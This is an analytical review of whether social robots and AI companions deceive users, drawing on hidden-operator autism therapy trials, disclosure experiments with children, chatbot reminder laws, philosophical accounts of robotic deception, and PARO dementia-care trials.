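There was a decent scientific case for DREAM. Most earlier studies of robots in autism therapy were small and exploratory, and the team used its operator-controlled sessions to design a robot that could do more by itself. But the code also requires a reason for the deception, and the team would probably have learned much the same about games, prompts and timing if the children had known about the operator.

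It is much harder to argue that no honest alternative was feasible, because other researchers were already using one. Richardson and Coeckelbergh report that Kerstin Dautenhahn and her colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire try to show children that remote-controlled devices make Kaspar move. They also cite a proposal by Pop, Pintea, Vanderborght and David that explaining how a robot works would distract autistic children, who tend to be interested in mechanical things. This is plausible, since a child who sees a remote control may want to spend the whole session pressing its buttons, but Richardson and Coeckelbergh offer no experiment to support the prediction. Even if it is right, a therapist could explain the robot after the last game.

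The worry about distraction also fits badly with Baron-Cohen's theory, according to which robots appeal to autistic children because they follow rules the children can work out. In a Wizard of Oz trial, a person chooses the robot's actions from moment to moment, so a child who tries to work out the robot's rules is studying the robot rather than the person controlling it. Richardson and Coeckelbergh come close to this point when they write that explanations of how things work may matter especially to autistic children, and that it is not easy to see how a robot under hidden control works.

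Knowing about the operator also doesn't have to spoil the game. MIT Media Lab's *Making new robot friends* describes a preschool visit in which the researcher who operated and voiced a robot showed children the control interface and let them all try out the robot's facial expressions. One boy then asked if he could teach the robot to make a paper aeroplane. When the researcher asked whether he wanted to teach the operator instead, he said he wanted to teach the robot. This is a single anecdote, and the boy may not have understood the explanation. Experiments on explaining robots to children offer better evidence on whether children understand such explanations.

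DREAM probably met the condition on distress. Few children would be severely upset by copying a robot playing with a toy car, although Richardson and Coeckelbergh asked for more discussion of the long-term effects of hidden control. Individual children may still react differently. Autistic people's views on hidden operators are hard to find, but Richardson and Coeckelbergh attached short interviews with two autistic children to their 2017 report. One boy was wary of robots because he had seen cartoons in which they were violent and threatened humanity. A boy like him might be relieved to hear that a person was controlling NAO, and keeping this from him could make the session more frightening.

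The 2016 report contains no plan for telling the children afterwards. Richardson and Coeckelbergh point out that the parents knew. But the code requires psychologists to explain a deception to the participants, who here were the children. A parent's permission is necessary for other reasons, but it doesn't correct what the child believes.

A better argument would have been that the code allows researchers to withhold an explanation for humane or scientific reasons, and some autistic four-year-olds would not follow one about a remote operator. But this would excuse withholding it only from those children. For other children, a therapist could bring the operator into the room, hold up the controller and let the child make NAO wave, which would take a minute or two.

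Hiding the operator in a game about toy cars is a mild deception, and nothing in DREAM's reports suggests that it hurt anyone. But the rules that Richardson and Coeckelbergh quote make no exception for mild deceptions, and the project could have run an honest version with little difficulty. Richardson and Coeckelbergh also quote Riek and Howard's proposed code for robot researchers, which recommends using Wizard of Oz control "as judiciously and carefully as possible".

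### From hidden control to supervised autonomy

DREAM planned from the start to replace the hidden operator, mainly to reduce the burden on therapists and save money. Under its alternative, called supervised autonomy, the robot works towards goals set by the therapist, who can take control at any time. Richardson and Coeckelbergh list three occasions for taking control: after each episode of therapy, whenever the therapist decides to step in, and when the robot gets stuck or triggers an ethical alarm. The people DREAM surveyed also preferred a supervised robot to a fully independent one.

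In the finished system, cameras and depth sensors tracked the child's gaze, movements and facial expressions. Software used this data to estimate how engaged the child was and how well they were doing, then proposed NAO's next action. The therapist could reject the proposal before NAO carried it out and choose something else.

This changes what the adults ought to tell the child. Under supervised autonomy, a child who assumes that NAO chooses its own actions is roughly right, since software chooses most of them, and only needs to learn that an adult can step in. The same assumption is seriously wrong when a hidden operator controls the robot. "NAO picks the next game, and I can change it" would be an accurate description of supervised autonomy and short enough for many young children. However, a therapist who overrules the software every few minutes is again operating the robot by hand, so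 the explanation should reflect how the robot is controlled in practice, whatever the designers call the system.

Parents, however, need to know more than before, because a supervised robot has to measure the child constantly to work and can misinterpret the child's behavior. DREAM's software identified facial expressions correctly about 64% of the time in realistic conditions. A consent form that mentions only a hidden operator would not tell parents about the constant measurement or the possible errors.

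Another team moved away from hidden control for a more practical reason. *Understanding Emotions in Children with Developmental Disabilities during Robot Therapy Using EDA* follows an earlier study in which the team used a hidden operator. They reasoned that the therapist should lead the session instead of the person controlling the robot. In the newer version, the NAO robot recognises a child's emotions and responds by itself. Lights in its eyes show the therapist which emotion it has detected, and the therapist can take over with a numeric keypad if the robot is wrong or if it is time to move on. The therapist could also easily show the child the keypad.

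### How well the therapy worked

DREAM's first phase, with the hidden operator, had mixed results. Each child had eight sessions with the robot and eight with a human partner, in random order. The children seemed to improve at turn-taking as much with the robot as with the person, or more, especially if they had started with low skills. For joint attention, the results were similar for most children. The robot did not improve imitation, which most of the children could already do well. The team also recruited 27 children for a randomised comparison of the supervised robot with ordinary therapy. In interim results from 2019, both groups improved at imitation and turn-taking, with no significant difference between them, but a real difference could easily go undetected in such a small sample.

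In December 2025, Daniel David and colleagues published better evidence from two larger randomised trials in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*. In one, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 had 12 sessions in a clinic, twice a week. In the other, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions with a simpler, portable set-up meant for schools and homes. In both trials, robot-assisted therapy worked as well as conventional therapy on imitation, joint attention and turn-taking. According to a news release reproduced in Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, a human therapist supervised the robot, and the team consulted parents, teachers and children when designing the trials.

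Both trials were much larger than most in the field, but neither included a group that received no therapy, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Young children pick up many of these skills as they grow, so the trials cannot show how much of the improvement came from either kind of therapy.

The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that the children in the clinic trial were also more engaged with the robot, as measured by smiling and eye contact. Autistic people who dislike eye contact may not accept it as a sign of success. In the portable trial, children imitated better when facing the robot than when facing a person. This may help a therapist hold a child's attention, but the therapy is meant to help children get on with people, and imitating a robot well is not evidence that it does.

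The two trials do not support secrecy either, because they compared a robot with a human therapist and did not test whether children did better if they thought the robot was acting on its own. If anything, they weaken the case for a hidden operator, since a robot supervised by a therapist matched conventional therapy.

Hidden operators are still used, however. In a study published in 2025, researchers used a Wizard of Oz interface to control a robot called QTrobot in social skills groups for autistic children. The robot seemed to encourage the children to start social exchanges, but the lag between the operator's command and the robot's response made it hard to fit its reactions into the group's conversation. Groups are difficult for an autonomous robot because several children may talk at once, so operators may remain useful there for longer than in one-to-one sessions. Operators could do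 the same job in plain view, which would not shorten the lag but would let the children see why the robot was slow to answer.

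## Whether explaining the machine changes belief, trust and closeness

Letting children see the operator would make a session more honest, but it might not change what they think of the robot or how much they like it. Several teams have tested the effects of explaining the robot, mostly to children, and the results depend heavily on what the explanation covers.

An explanation can cover three facts: that the thing is a machine, who or what controls it, and which mental capacities it lacks. Someone can know one of these without the others. For example, an adult may know that an AI companion is software and still think it misses them when they log off.

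### Telling children what NAO cannot do

In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), van Straten, Peter and colleagues tested an explanation of the mental limits of a robot, NAO. They analysed data from 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9, each of whom met NAO once for about 12 minutes. NAO asked for the child's name, age and favourite colour, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside the child and the robot and interrupted 14 times.

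The researchers randomly assigned half the children to a "transparent" group, in which the experimenter used these interruptions to explain what NAO lacked. After NAO asked about favourite colours, she said that robots don't have favourite things. She later explained that NAO could not think up riddles, would not notice losing a game and "doesn't feel anything". The other half, the control group, heard trivia of almost the same length, such as which creatures appear in fairy tales. NAO said the same lines to both groups.

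The experimenter also demonstrated some of NAO's limits. When NAO asked a question about fries and pancakes, she suggested that the child answer "pizza", and NAO had no sensible reply. She turned NAO round, and it carried on talking with its back to the child. Her explanations came to 512 words, with more than one interruption a minute, which is far more disclosure than a line at the top of a chat window provides.

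Afterwards, a second assistant asked the children to rate a series of statements from 1 to 5.

| What the children rated | Control group | Transparent group | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAO can think, choose and have feelings | 3.53 | 1.60 | 2.98 |
| NAO is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 1.35 |
| NAO is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 1.19 |
| Trust in NAO | 4.33 | 3.89 | 0.58 |
| Talking to NAO felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 0.37 |
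| Closeness to NAO | 3.89 | 3.75 | 0.19 |

The last column shows the gap between the two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, which makes effects on different scales comparable. It is calculated from the means and standard deviations that van Straten and colleagues reported. For the belief that NAO is alive, the gap is 1.16 points and the spread is 0.86, which gives 1.35. For trust, it is 0.44 divided by 0.76, or 0.58, and for closeness, 0.14 divided by 0.73, or 0.19. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average control child thought NAO more alive than about 91% of the transparent group did. The equivalent figure for closeness is 58%, where 50% would mean no difference. Only the difference in closeness was not statistically significant.

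The very large figure in the first row needs some discounting. When a child has just heard that "robots can't think on their own", their rating of the statement "Nao can think for itself" partly measures whether they remember the lesson. Van Straten and colleagues anticipated this and included a second scale with less overlap, which also showed a difference of more than two standard deviations. They also asked the children to place NAO on a nine-point line from human to machine. The control group averaged 5.03, near the midpoint, and the transparent group averaged 6.00. If the children had only been repeating the experimenter, they would probably have put NAO much closer to the machine end. The explanations seem to have changed their beliefs, but many still thought of NAO as something between human and machine.

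Trust scores varied much more in the transparent group (a standard deviation of 0.94) than in the control group (0.53), which suggests that some children lost a good deal of trust and others almost none. However, the control group's scores were so near the top of the scale that they had little room to vary.

A loss of trust is also not necessarily a bad outcome. One statement on the trust scale was that NAO could keep the child's secrets, but an assistant was controlling the robot from a distance, where possible out of the child's line of sight. The experimenter had introduced this assistant and asked the children not to distract her from her work, without saying what it was. Even the transparent group, which learned a lot about NAO's mind, was misled about who controlled it, because the children were told that everything NAO did was "determined by the computer inside it".

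After every child had taken part, the experimenter debriefed the class in a presentation. She told them that some children had heard different information from others, described NAO's limits and explained that it did not work on its own. The researchers learned from the children's reactions that most had not noticed that the robot was being controlled remotely.

### A small effect on closeness could have gone undetected

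Van Straten and colleagues conclude that children's feelings of friendship towards the robot don't seem to depend on how they perceive it. They point out that children of this age also feel close to pets, television characters and imaginary friends. The idea is reasonable, but the trial was too small to establish it.

The researchers planned for a medium-sized effect of about half a standard deviation and calculated that 128 children would give them an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect on closeness was 0.19 standard deviations, a trial with 72 children in each group had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required roughly 430 children in each group. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.52, so the explanations might have made children feel slightly closer to NAO or reduced closeness almost as much as they seem to have reduced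 trust.

The results show that the belief that NAO is alive changed much more than closeness did. The lowest plausible effect on that belief, about 1.0, is well above the highest plausible effect on closeness.

These studies provide little evidence about autism therapy. Van Straten and colleagues excluded three autistic children because autistic people may find friendships harder to form and may attribute human traits to things differently. Including them and adjusting for their diagnosis did not change the results, but three children are far too few to show how autistic children respond. A child who loves mechanisms might take the explanation more seriously than the others did, or like NAO better because of it.

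### Explaining how a robot works

Earlier researchers had mostly found that explanations made no difference. In 2001, Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues introduced 60 children to two robots at MIT (*Encounters with Kismet and Cog*). Thirty of them played with Cog, a humanoid torso that could imitate arm movements. Brian Scassellati, who had led its development, then showed them the computers that ran it and the monitors that displayed its camera images, before letting them control it.

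The team had expected this to weaken the children's sense that Cog was alive, but it had "very little visible effect". Blair, a nine-year-old, had first thought Cog was alive because it moved on its own. After controlling it, she said it felt more alive, "maybe because this time I got to move it". She also thought Cog's feelings were hurt because someone had taken its arm off.

Turkle and colleagues describe this work as exploratory, and they had no comparison group that spent the same time with Cog without the explanation. Driving a robot is also fun, so any effect of seeing the machinery was mixed with the effect of a second, more exciting play session. The two effects could have worked in opposite directions.

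According to van Straten and colleagues' summary, Bumby and Dautenhahn similarly reported that children still credited a robot with feelings and free will after watching someone program it and hearing how it worked.

A later experiment suggests that seeing how a robot is controlled affects younger children's beliefs about it more than older children's. Cameron, Fernando and colleagues (2017), in *You made him be alive*, showed 72 children a humanoid robot called Zeno, about 60 centimetres tall, with a lifelike face. For some children, the experimenter pressed a button on Zeno's chest to make it look happy or sad. For others, the experimenter secretly triggered the same expressions from a laptop, and a third group rated Zeno before it had moved. Positive ratings meant more like a person and negative ratings more like a machine. Children aged six and under averaged 0.24 when the control was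 hidden and −0.70 when they saw the button pressed. The older children averaged −0.17 and −0.43, a difference that was not significant. Each average comes from only about a dozen children, but a plausible explanation is that the older children learned less from seeing the button because they already thought of Zeno as slightly more machine than person.

Van Straten tested the effect of the hidden operator again in a larger study, *The wizard and I* (2022). The 168 children, aged 7 to 10, each met NAO once, and the researchers varied whether the children knew that a person was controlling it. Those who knew saw NAO as less autonomous and less humanlike. The study found no effect on whether the children thought it was alive, how close they felt to it or how much they trusted it.

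These results weaken the case for secrecy in trials like DREAM. The best available evidence gives little support to the fear that a visible operator would spoil a child's bond with the robot. But the children in the 2022 study had only one session, and a trial of this size could miss a small effect. The study also didn't test whether the controls would distract autistic children, which was the objection DREAM's ethicists cited.

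### Calling it a robot or a friend

*Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* (Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues, 2016) tested only how an adult introduces the robot. Twenty-two children aged three to seven met Tega, a fluffy robot that a hidden operator controlled. In one group, the experimenter called Tega the child's new friend and said that "you two" would play a game. In the other, she called Tega "the robot" and "it".

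The children's stated beliefs did not differ between the groups. Across both, every child who answered said Tega could be happy, and 74% said it could think. The "robot" group looked at Tega more during a picture task (46% of the time, against 34%), but the "friend" group looked at it more during one turn of a sorting game (49% against 20%). The researchers think the "robot" group looked longer in the picture task because Tega seemed more novel to them. With so few children and so many measures, chance is at least as good an explanation.

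Van Straten and colleagues offer two reasons why they found large effects when these earlier teams did not. First, the earlier teams told children that the robot was a machine or showed them how it worked, but did not say that it could not think or feel. Children can believe that something was built by people and can also be sad, so learning how a robot works need not change their view of its feelings. Second, the earlier teams used less sensitive measures, such as group discussions, open questions and yes-or-no answers. A child whose belief has weakened may still answer "yes", but can move from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale.

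Both reasons are plausible, and the small samples are a third. With 11 children in each group, Kory Westlund and colleagues could reliably detect only a very large difference. But the content of the explanation probably matters most, because a four-year-old who hears "You are going to play a game with it" learns almost nothing about whether Tega can be lonely.

### When the robot explains itself

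In the 2020 experiment, van Straten and colleagues had a person explain NAO's limits, partly because children would find an adult more credible. They also noted that a robot that explains it has no self-awareness paradoxically seems to know something about itself. An AI companion usually has no adult beside it, so it has to give this explanation itself.

*Transparent robots* (2023) tested the paradoxical case in which the disclosure comes from the robot itself. Some of the 276 children, aged 8 to 10, heard the robot say that it was a machine and lacked human mental capacities. These children trusted it less and felt less close to it. How humanlike the children found the robot statistically accounted for at least part of both effects. Closeness therefore seems to depend at least partly on what children believe about the robot, contrary to what the 2020 results had suggested.

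The difference has two obvious explanations. The 2023 study had nearly twice as many children, so it was better able to detect a modest loss of closeness. Or hearing "I have no feelings" from the robot you are playing with may be more off-putting than hearing an adult say the robot has none. An experiment that compared the two speakers directly could distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the 2023 study is closer to a chatbot user's situation, and it is evidence against assuming that disclosure never affects a bond.

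The robot studies are a poorer guide to convincing a chatbot user. The pizza demonstration worked because NAO had lines only for fries and pancakes, whereas a language model would reply fluently about pizza too. Telling a child that a robot can say only what someone has put into its computer beforehand was a fair description of NAO in 2020, but it would be misleading for a robot that runs on a language model. Van Straten and colleagues anticipated that what counts as transparent information would change with the technology.

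### Labels on chatbots

When people do not know whether they are talking to a person, a label can change how close they feel to their partner. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran two randomised studies in which 492 people held text conversations based on the "Fast Friends" procedure, where two strangers get to know each other by answering increasingly personal questions. In the emotional conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human.

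The AI's advantage therefore depended on a false label. A company could presumably gain the same advantage by letting customers think a chatbot is a person. Bastian Schiller, one of the researchers, said in a University of Freiburg news release that chatbots might offer something like a relationship to people with few social contacts, but warned that someone could deliberately manipulate emotional closeness.

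Most people who download an AI companion already know that it is an AI, however, so the label tells them nothing new. The warm, attentive replies they read afterwards may matter more than a notice at the start of the conversation. In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026), an experiment on closeness with language models, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues found that people's reactions depended on how good and how humanlike they thought the replies were.

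Users' motives matter too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Among the chatbot users, those who wanted social connection attributed more human traits to it. No group received a disclosure, so the trial doesn't show whether one would have helped. But a person who wants company may be less willing to be talked out of seeing the chatbot as a bit like a friend.

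### Whether reminders can harm lonely users

Some American states, including New York and California, now require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. In an opinion paper published in February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders may fail or even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning.

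The two researchers start from the laws' aim of keeping people from becoming emotionally dependent. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know they are talking to software, so a reminder tells them nothing new. It might even strengthen the attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to increase closeness. WUWM (2026) reports that the researchers also worry that users will reveal intimate things without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

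Their other concern is that reminders might distress users. Some users take comfort from a chatbot and are also sad that it isn't a person. For someone who feels that nobody else supports them, a reminder during a painful conversation could make them lonelier. In the most extreme case, Campos-Castillo says, a reminder that the companion does not exist in this reality could encourage thoughts of suicide as a way of joining it. She refers to a young person who expressed a wish to join a chatbot in a final message before dying by suicide.

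The strongest of these arguments is that reminders do not prevent attachment, and the robot experiments partly support it. Calling Tega a robot did not change what children believed, and even 14 explanations of NAO's limits had no clear effect on closeness. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are discussing reminders that a chatbot is not human. In the 2023 study, the robot also explained which mental capacities it lacked, and this disclosure reduced closeness, at least in children.

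The argument about harm is more speculative. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo did not run an experiment, and a single terrible message cannot show that a reminder would have made things worse. Their two predictions also apply to different kinds of users. People who relax when they remember that nobody is judging them may confide more, while people who wanted a person to be there may feel abandoned. Both reactions are plausible, and an average across all users could hide them.

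Still, the possible harm is serious enough to affect when a reminder should appear. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not oppose all reminders, and think they are probably less risky in less emotional conversations. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to study when a chatbot should pause reminders, how best to word them, and how they affect emotional dependence. A notice at sign-up or an honest answer when a user asks avoids most of the danger they describe, unlike a timer that interrupts a suicidal user every few hours with the same sentence.

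The statement "I am an AI" is unlikely to upset many people or to correct a belief that the chatbot misses them. Telling them that it does not miss them is more likely to do both.

### What disclosure is likely to change

An explanation will probably change a person's beliefs if it addresses the beliefs they hold. Telling children that NAO could not think or feel had large effects on what they said about its mind, and telling them about the operator made it seem less autonomous. Trust may also fall moderately. Closeness may fall a little or not at all, so developers should not count on disclosure to prevent attachment.

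It is much less certain how long these effects last. Van Straten and colleagues questioned the children straight after the session. For people with dementia, duration could matter more than the size of the initial effect, since a resident may take a robot cat for a machine one day and a live animal the next. It would be rash to apply the figures for Dutch eight-year-olds to people with dementia.

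A disclosure can also succeed without making the person stop caring about the machine. In the transparent group, children gave NAO an average of 3.75 out of 5 for closeness soon after hearing that it felt nothing. Most of them seem to have understood the explanation and liked the robot anyway, much as people like a character in a film.

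## Whether lifelike design deceives, and whether a benefit can excuse it

A child who has just heard that the NAO robot feels nothing may still like it, so people can be fond of a robot without believing anything false about it. But some residents with dementia mistook a robot for a living animal, sometimes without being told it was one. Philosophers disagree about whether a lifelike robot deceives such people and, if it does, whether the comfort it brings makes the deception acceptable.

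### Five accounts of deception

Part of the dispute concerns five principles for robotics from a retreat sponsored by two British research councils. Under the fourth, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and users should be able to see that the robots are machines. Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, argue that several of the principles are hard to interpret. They define deception narrowly, as "the intentional creation of false beliefs", and count a robot as deceptive only if its design misleads people into thinking they have met a real human or animal. By this standard PARO is not deceptive, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to mistake it for a live seal.

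In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) report and criticise this definition. They think deception needs no intention, and they focus on the person who has the false belief. Some care homes give people with dementia ordinary baby dolls, made for children, to prompt memories and conversation. Some residents believe that their doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed so that it can sleep. Sharkey and Sharkey count this as deception, though the manufacturers did not intend it. They also count less dramatic mistakes than Sorell and Draper do, such as that of a resident who knows that PARO is a robot but thinks it loves her.

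Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, looks at the signals a robot gives. On his definition, robotic deception occurs when three conditions hold:

- the robot uses a signal, such as speech or a humanlike cue
- the signal violates the expectations people usually have of such signals, most often because it is false or misleading
- this serves some ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to a third party such as its manufacturer.

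Danaher then sorts robot deception into three types, according to what is misrepresented. In external state deception, a robot misrepresents the outside world, for instance by giving a false weather report. In superficial state deception, it suggests an inner state it lacks, for instance by acting sad. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity it has, for instance by turning its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps filming. Danaher considers this last type the most worrying and compares it to betrayal.

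Danaher thinks that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all, because nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. His partner has to judge his love by how he behaves, and he sees no good reason to demand more of a robot, such as a biological brain. If a robot behaves consistently, and in enough different ways, as though it cares about someone, that person is justified in treating the care as real. Danaher presents this as a claim about evidence and takes no position on what feelings are. In *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, Coggins (2025) rejects a related argument by philosophers who use the sociology of everyday life to defend friendships with robots.

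Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, doubts that "deception" is a helpful word for what robots do. He compares robots to stage magic, which needs an audience that takes part. In his view, the designer, the robot and the user create the illusion together, and the setting affects what it means. He therefore asks what is going on and whether it is good for the people involved, rather than what is real and what is illusion. He still holds designers responsible for the role they give a robot, and notes that some people have much more power than others over the performance.

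After reviewing the dementia studies, Wang and colleagues concluded that no existing definition of deception distinguishes willing pretence from mistaken belief. Under their own definition, a person is deceived when a fast impression gives her a false belief (that the robot is alive, likes her or is her child) and slower reasoning does not correct it.

### How the accounts handle three cases

The accounts give different answers about three situations in dementia care. In one, PARO simply appears in the day room. In another, a carer gets a resident out of bed by telling her the robot cat is waiting for her. In the third, a resident knows the cat is a machine and talks to it anyway.

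| What deception requires | PARO with no introduction | "The cat is waiting for you" | Resident plays along |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intended false belief | No, unless someone wanted residents to think it was alive | Yes, if the carer meant her to believe it and she did | No |
| Any false belief | Yes, for residents who think it is alive or has feelings | Yes, if she believes it | No |
| A misleading signal from the robot | Usually no | Not by the robot, though the carer may be lying | No |
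| A harmful joint performance | Depends on how it affects the residents | Depends on how it affects her, with the carer sharing responsibility | No |
| A first impression that reflection does not correct | Yes, for residents who make this mistake | Yes, if she makes this mistake | No |

On all five accounts, a resident who plays along is not deceived, although Danaher's needs some interpretation because his three conditions do not mention whether anyone believes the signal. He would presumably say that a purr violates no expectation when the listener treats it as part of a game.

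His account is less convincing about PARO. He accepts that people can draw the wrong conclusion from a few cues, and says that they should then look at more of the robot's behaviour. Someone who wonders whether PARO is a live seal could notice that it never eats. But a person with severe dementia may be unable to check this or remember the result. And even if behaviour is good evidence of feelings, that does not make a resident right to think a battery-powered robot is an animal.

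A carer's remark that the cat is waiting exposes a different gap. The robot may be switched off on a shelf, so only the carer is giving a misleading signal. Coeckelbergh's account handles this case better because it includes everyone in the room, but it doesn't settle whether the remark is deceptive. Under the intention test, the answer depends on what the carer meant, so the same sentence could be a joke with one resident and a lie to another.

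The definition that Wang and colleagues propose attributes mistaken beliefs to a failure of reflection, so it would miss mistakes that people reason their way into. The woman who suspected an injury because the robot cat never walked had noticed something odd and looked for an explanation. That sounds more like slow thinking than a snap judgement, but her conclusion was still wrong. Researchers would also find it hard to tell from outside which type of thinking produced a belief.

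For dementia care, Sharkey and Sharkey's account is probably the most useful, because it focuses on residents who have misunderstood. Under an intention test, a manufacturer could keep saying that nobody meant any harm, even after many reports of residents trying to feed the robots. Sharkey and Sharkey borrow a better test of responsibility from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who points out that a deception can be "foreseen but not intended". A drawback of their broad definition is that "deception" no longer implies that anyone did wrong. They accept this and treat whether a deception is wrong as a separate question.

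### The argument from benefit

Sorell and Draper, as Sharkey and Sharkey describe their view, think that deception by robots is wrong only when the deceiver is serving his own interests. Sharkey and Sharkey think good intentions are not enough and would judge a deception by its likely effects on individuals and society. Either view leaves room for an excuse that many carers would recognise:

1. The robot helps the person.
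2. The help depends on a false belief about the robot.
3. No honest alternative would help as much.
4. The person would accept the deception for the sake of the help.

On this argument, the deception is acceptable if all four are true. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a care team could use a robot despite the deception if the therapeutic benefits greatly exceed the ethical risks. They add that whoever makes this decision may have interests of their own.

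A benefit can excuse a deception only if the deception helps to produce it. If PARO calms people just as well when they know it is a machine, its calming effect is a good reason to use it but doesn't justify misleading anyone about what it is.

### Whether the robot helps

The best-known objection to the first premise is philosophical. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In The Hands Of Machines*, grant that some older people may become attached to robots, feel loved by them and be happier as a result. But they argue that most of us want to have friends, not merely to believe that we have them. They cite Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people a convincing illusion of a much better life. Most people would refuse to swap their real life for it. They conclude that a person who feels cared for by a robot is happier but no better off, and even that the robot harms her.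 Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, repeats the point by distinguishing happiness from the objective elements of welfare.

This argument is strong for a healthy 70-year-old whose family buys her a robot to replace their visits, but weaker for someone with severe dementia who is frightened every afternoon. Relief from fear is good for her on almost any theory of welfare, and she may no longer have plans that an illusion could frustrate. Sparrow and Sparrow also hold that people have a duty to see the world as it is, but she can hardly have a duty that she is unable to fulfil. Their remaining objection is that people who manipulate her beliefs, even to make her happy, treat her as an object and fail to respect her, and evidence that she feels better does not answer that objection.

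Trials can test whether she does feel better. Moyle and colleagues ran a large one in south-east Queensland, Australia, reported in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017). They recruited 415 people with dementia from 28 care facilities and randomly assigned each facility to one of three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. The second group had the same sessions with a plush version, a PARO with its robotic features disabled. The third group received usual care.

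In coded videos of the residents, PARO increased pleasure and reduced agitation more than usual care did. Residents talked more and looked at it more than they did with the plush version, but PARO had no clear advantage over the plush version for mood or agitation. The three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. PARO therefore seems to hold people's attention and improve how they feel while they are with it, but the trial gives little reason to expect calmer behaviour during the rest of the week.

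*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) reports the newer group-home trial. It took place in six Japanese group homes, small residences for people with dementia. Staff put PARO on a table in the common room for an hour, announced "PARO is here" and "Please play with PARO", and then mostly let participants use it on their own. They provided one robot for every four or five participants and stepped in if someone monopolised it. The researchers randomly assigned facilities to hold these sessions once or three times a week for a month.

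The researchers analysed results from 85 people, 53 in the once-weekly group and 32 in the other. Staff rated the severity of 12 symptoms, such as agitation and anxiety, and how much each symptom burdened them. The burden score, on a scale from 0 to 60, improved by 3.3 points more in the group with three sessions (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.3). Severity, on a scale from 0 to 36, improved by 2.0 points more, but the interval ran from a 4.1-point advantage to a 0.2-point disadvantage. Inoue and colleagues attribute this non-significant result to low statistical power. The pandemic had stopped the trial early, well short of its target of 147 people, which reduced its chance of detecting the expected effect from 80% to 59%. Their explanation is plausible, but a very small effect could equally explain the result.

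The trial has other weaknesses. It had no group without PARO, so it can only show whether more sessions work better than fewer. The group with three sessions started with milder symptoms and a lower burden. The assessors did not know which homes had more sessions, but the care workers who supplied the ratings presumably did. One of the researchers was Shibata, PARO's inventor.

The clearest improvement was also in the burden on staff. That can help residents, who suffer when exhausted carers leave. But the argument from benefit is that deceiving someone can be justified by the good it does her, so a lighter workload for her carer supports it only indirectly.

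Pooling earlier trials does not make the evidence much stronger. Pu, Moyle and colleagues (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Social Robots for Older Adults*, reviewed 11 randomised trials and included nine studies in a meta-analysis. The average effects on agitation, anxiety and quality of life favoured the robots, but none was statistically significant. The analysis predates the Japanese trial, which had no comparison group without a robot and so would add little. Much of the remaining evidence is descriptive. Only nine of the 26 dementia studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed measured outcomes quantitatively.

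The first premise is therefore probably true in a modest form. Many residents enjoy PARO and respond to it. A lasting effect on their symptoms is possible, but the trials have not established one.

### Whether the help depends on a false belief

In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) defends the second premise, although he uses it to condemn robot pets. He argues that real pets are good for people partly because they have experiences of their own. A dog shares a walk with its owner, needs her and is pleased to see her. A robot dog only imitates this, so he thinks a lonely person must mistake it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal to get most of the benefits. Sparrow and Sparrow admit that people might be amused by a robot without being deluded, but they compare this to enjoying an interesting view from the window and doubt that it would do much lasting good.

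One reply is that emotional responses to a robot don't have to depend on a belief about it. As Danaher describes their view, Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel argue that humanlike cues trigger an immediate reaction, before anyone has worked out what the robot feels. A resident may relax when she strokes warm fur that moves under her hand, just as a film can frighten someone who knows that the monster is an actor. Sparrow's claim is hard to test against this reply because he refers to unconscious mistakes, and so could describe any such reaction as an unconscious belief.

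The Australian trial does not settle whether PARO has to deceive people to help them. It compared a robot that moved, made sounds and responded to touch with a plush version that did not, but it did not control what residents believed about either. One resident could have taken the plush seal for a sleeping animal, as some people with dementia take a motionless doll for a baby. Another could have known that PARO was a machine and enjoyed how it behaved. If PARO did better than the plush version, this would show that movement and sound help, but not that anybody had to be fooled. If both worked equally well, a false belief could still be responsible for both results.

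To test the second premise, researchers would have to give everyone the same working PARO and vary the explanation. Staff in some homes would say at every session that PARO is a robot, and staff in others would say only "PARO is here". They would also need to ask residents what they thought PARO was, ideally more than once. If the honest introduction changed residents' beliefs and they still became as calm as the other residents, that would be evidence against the premise.

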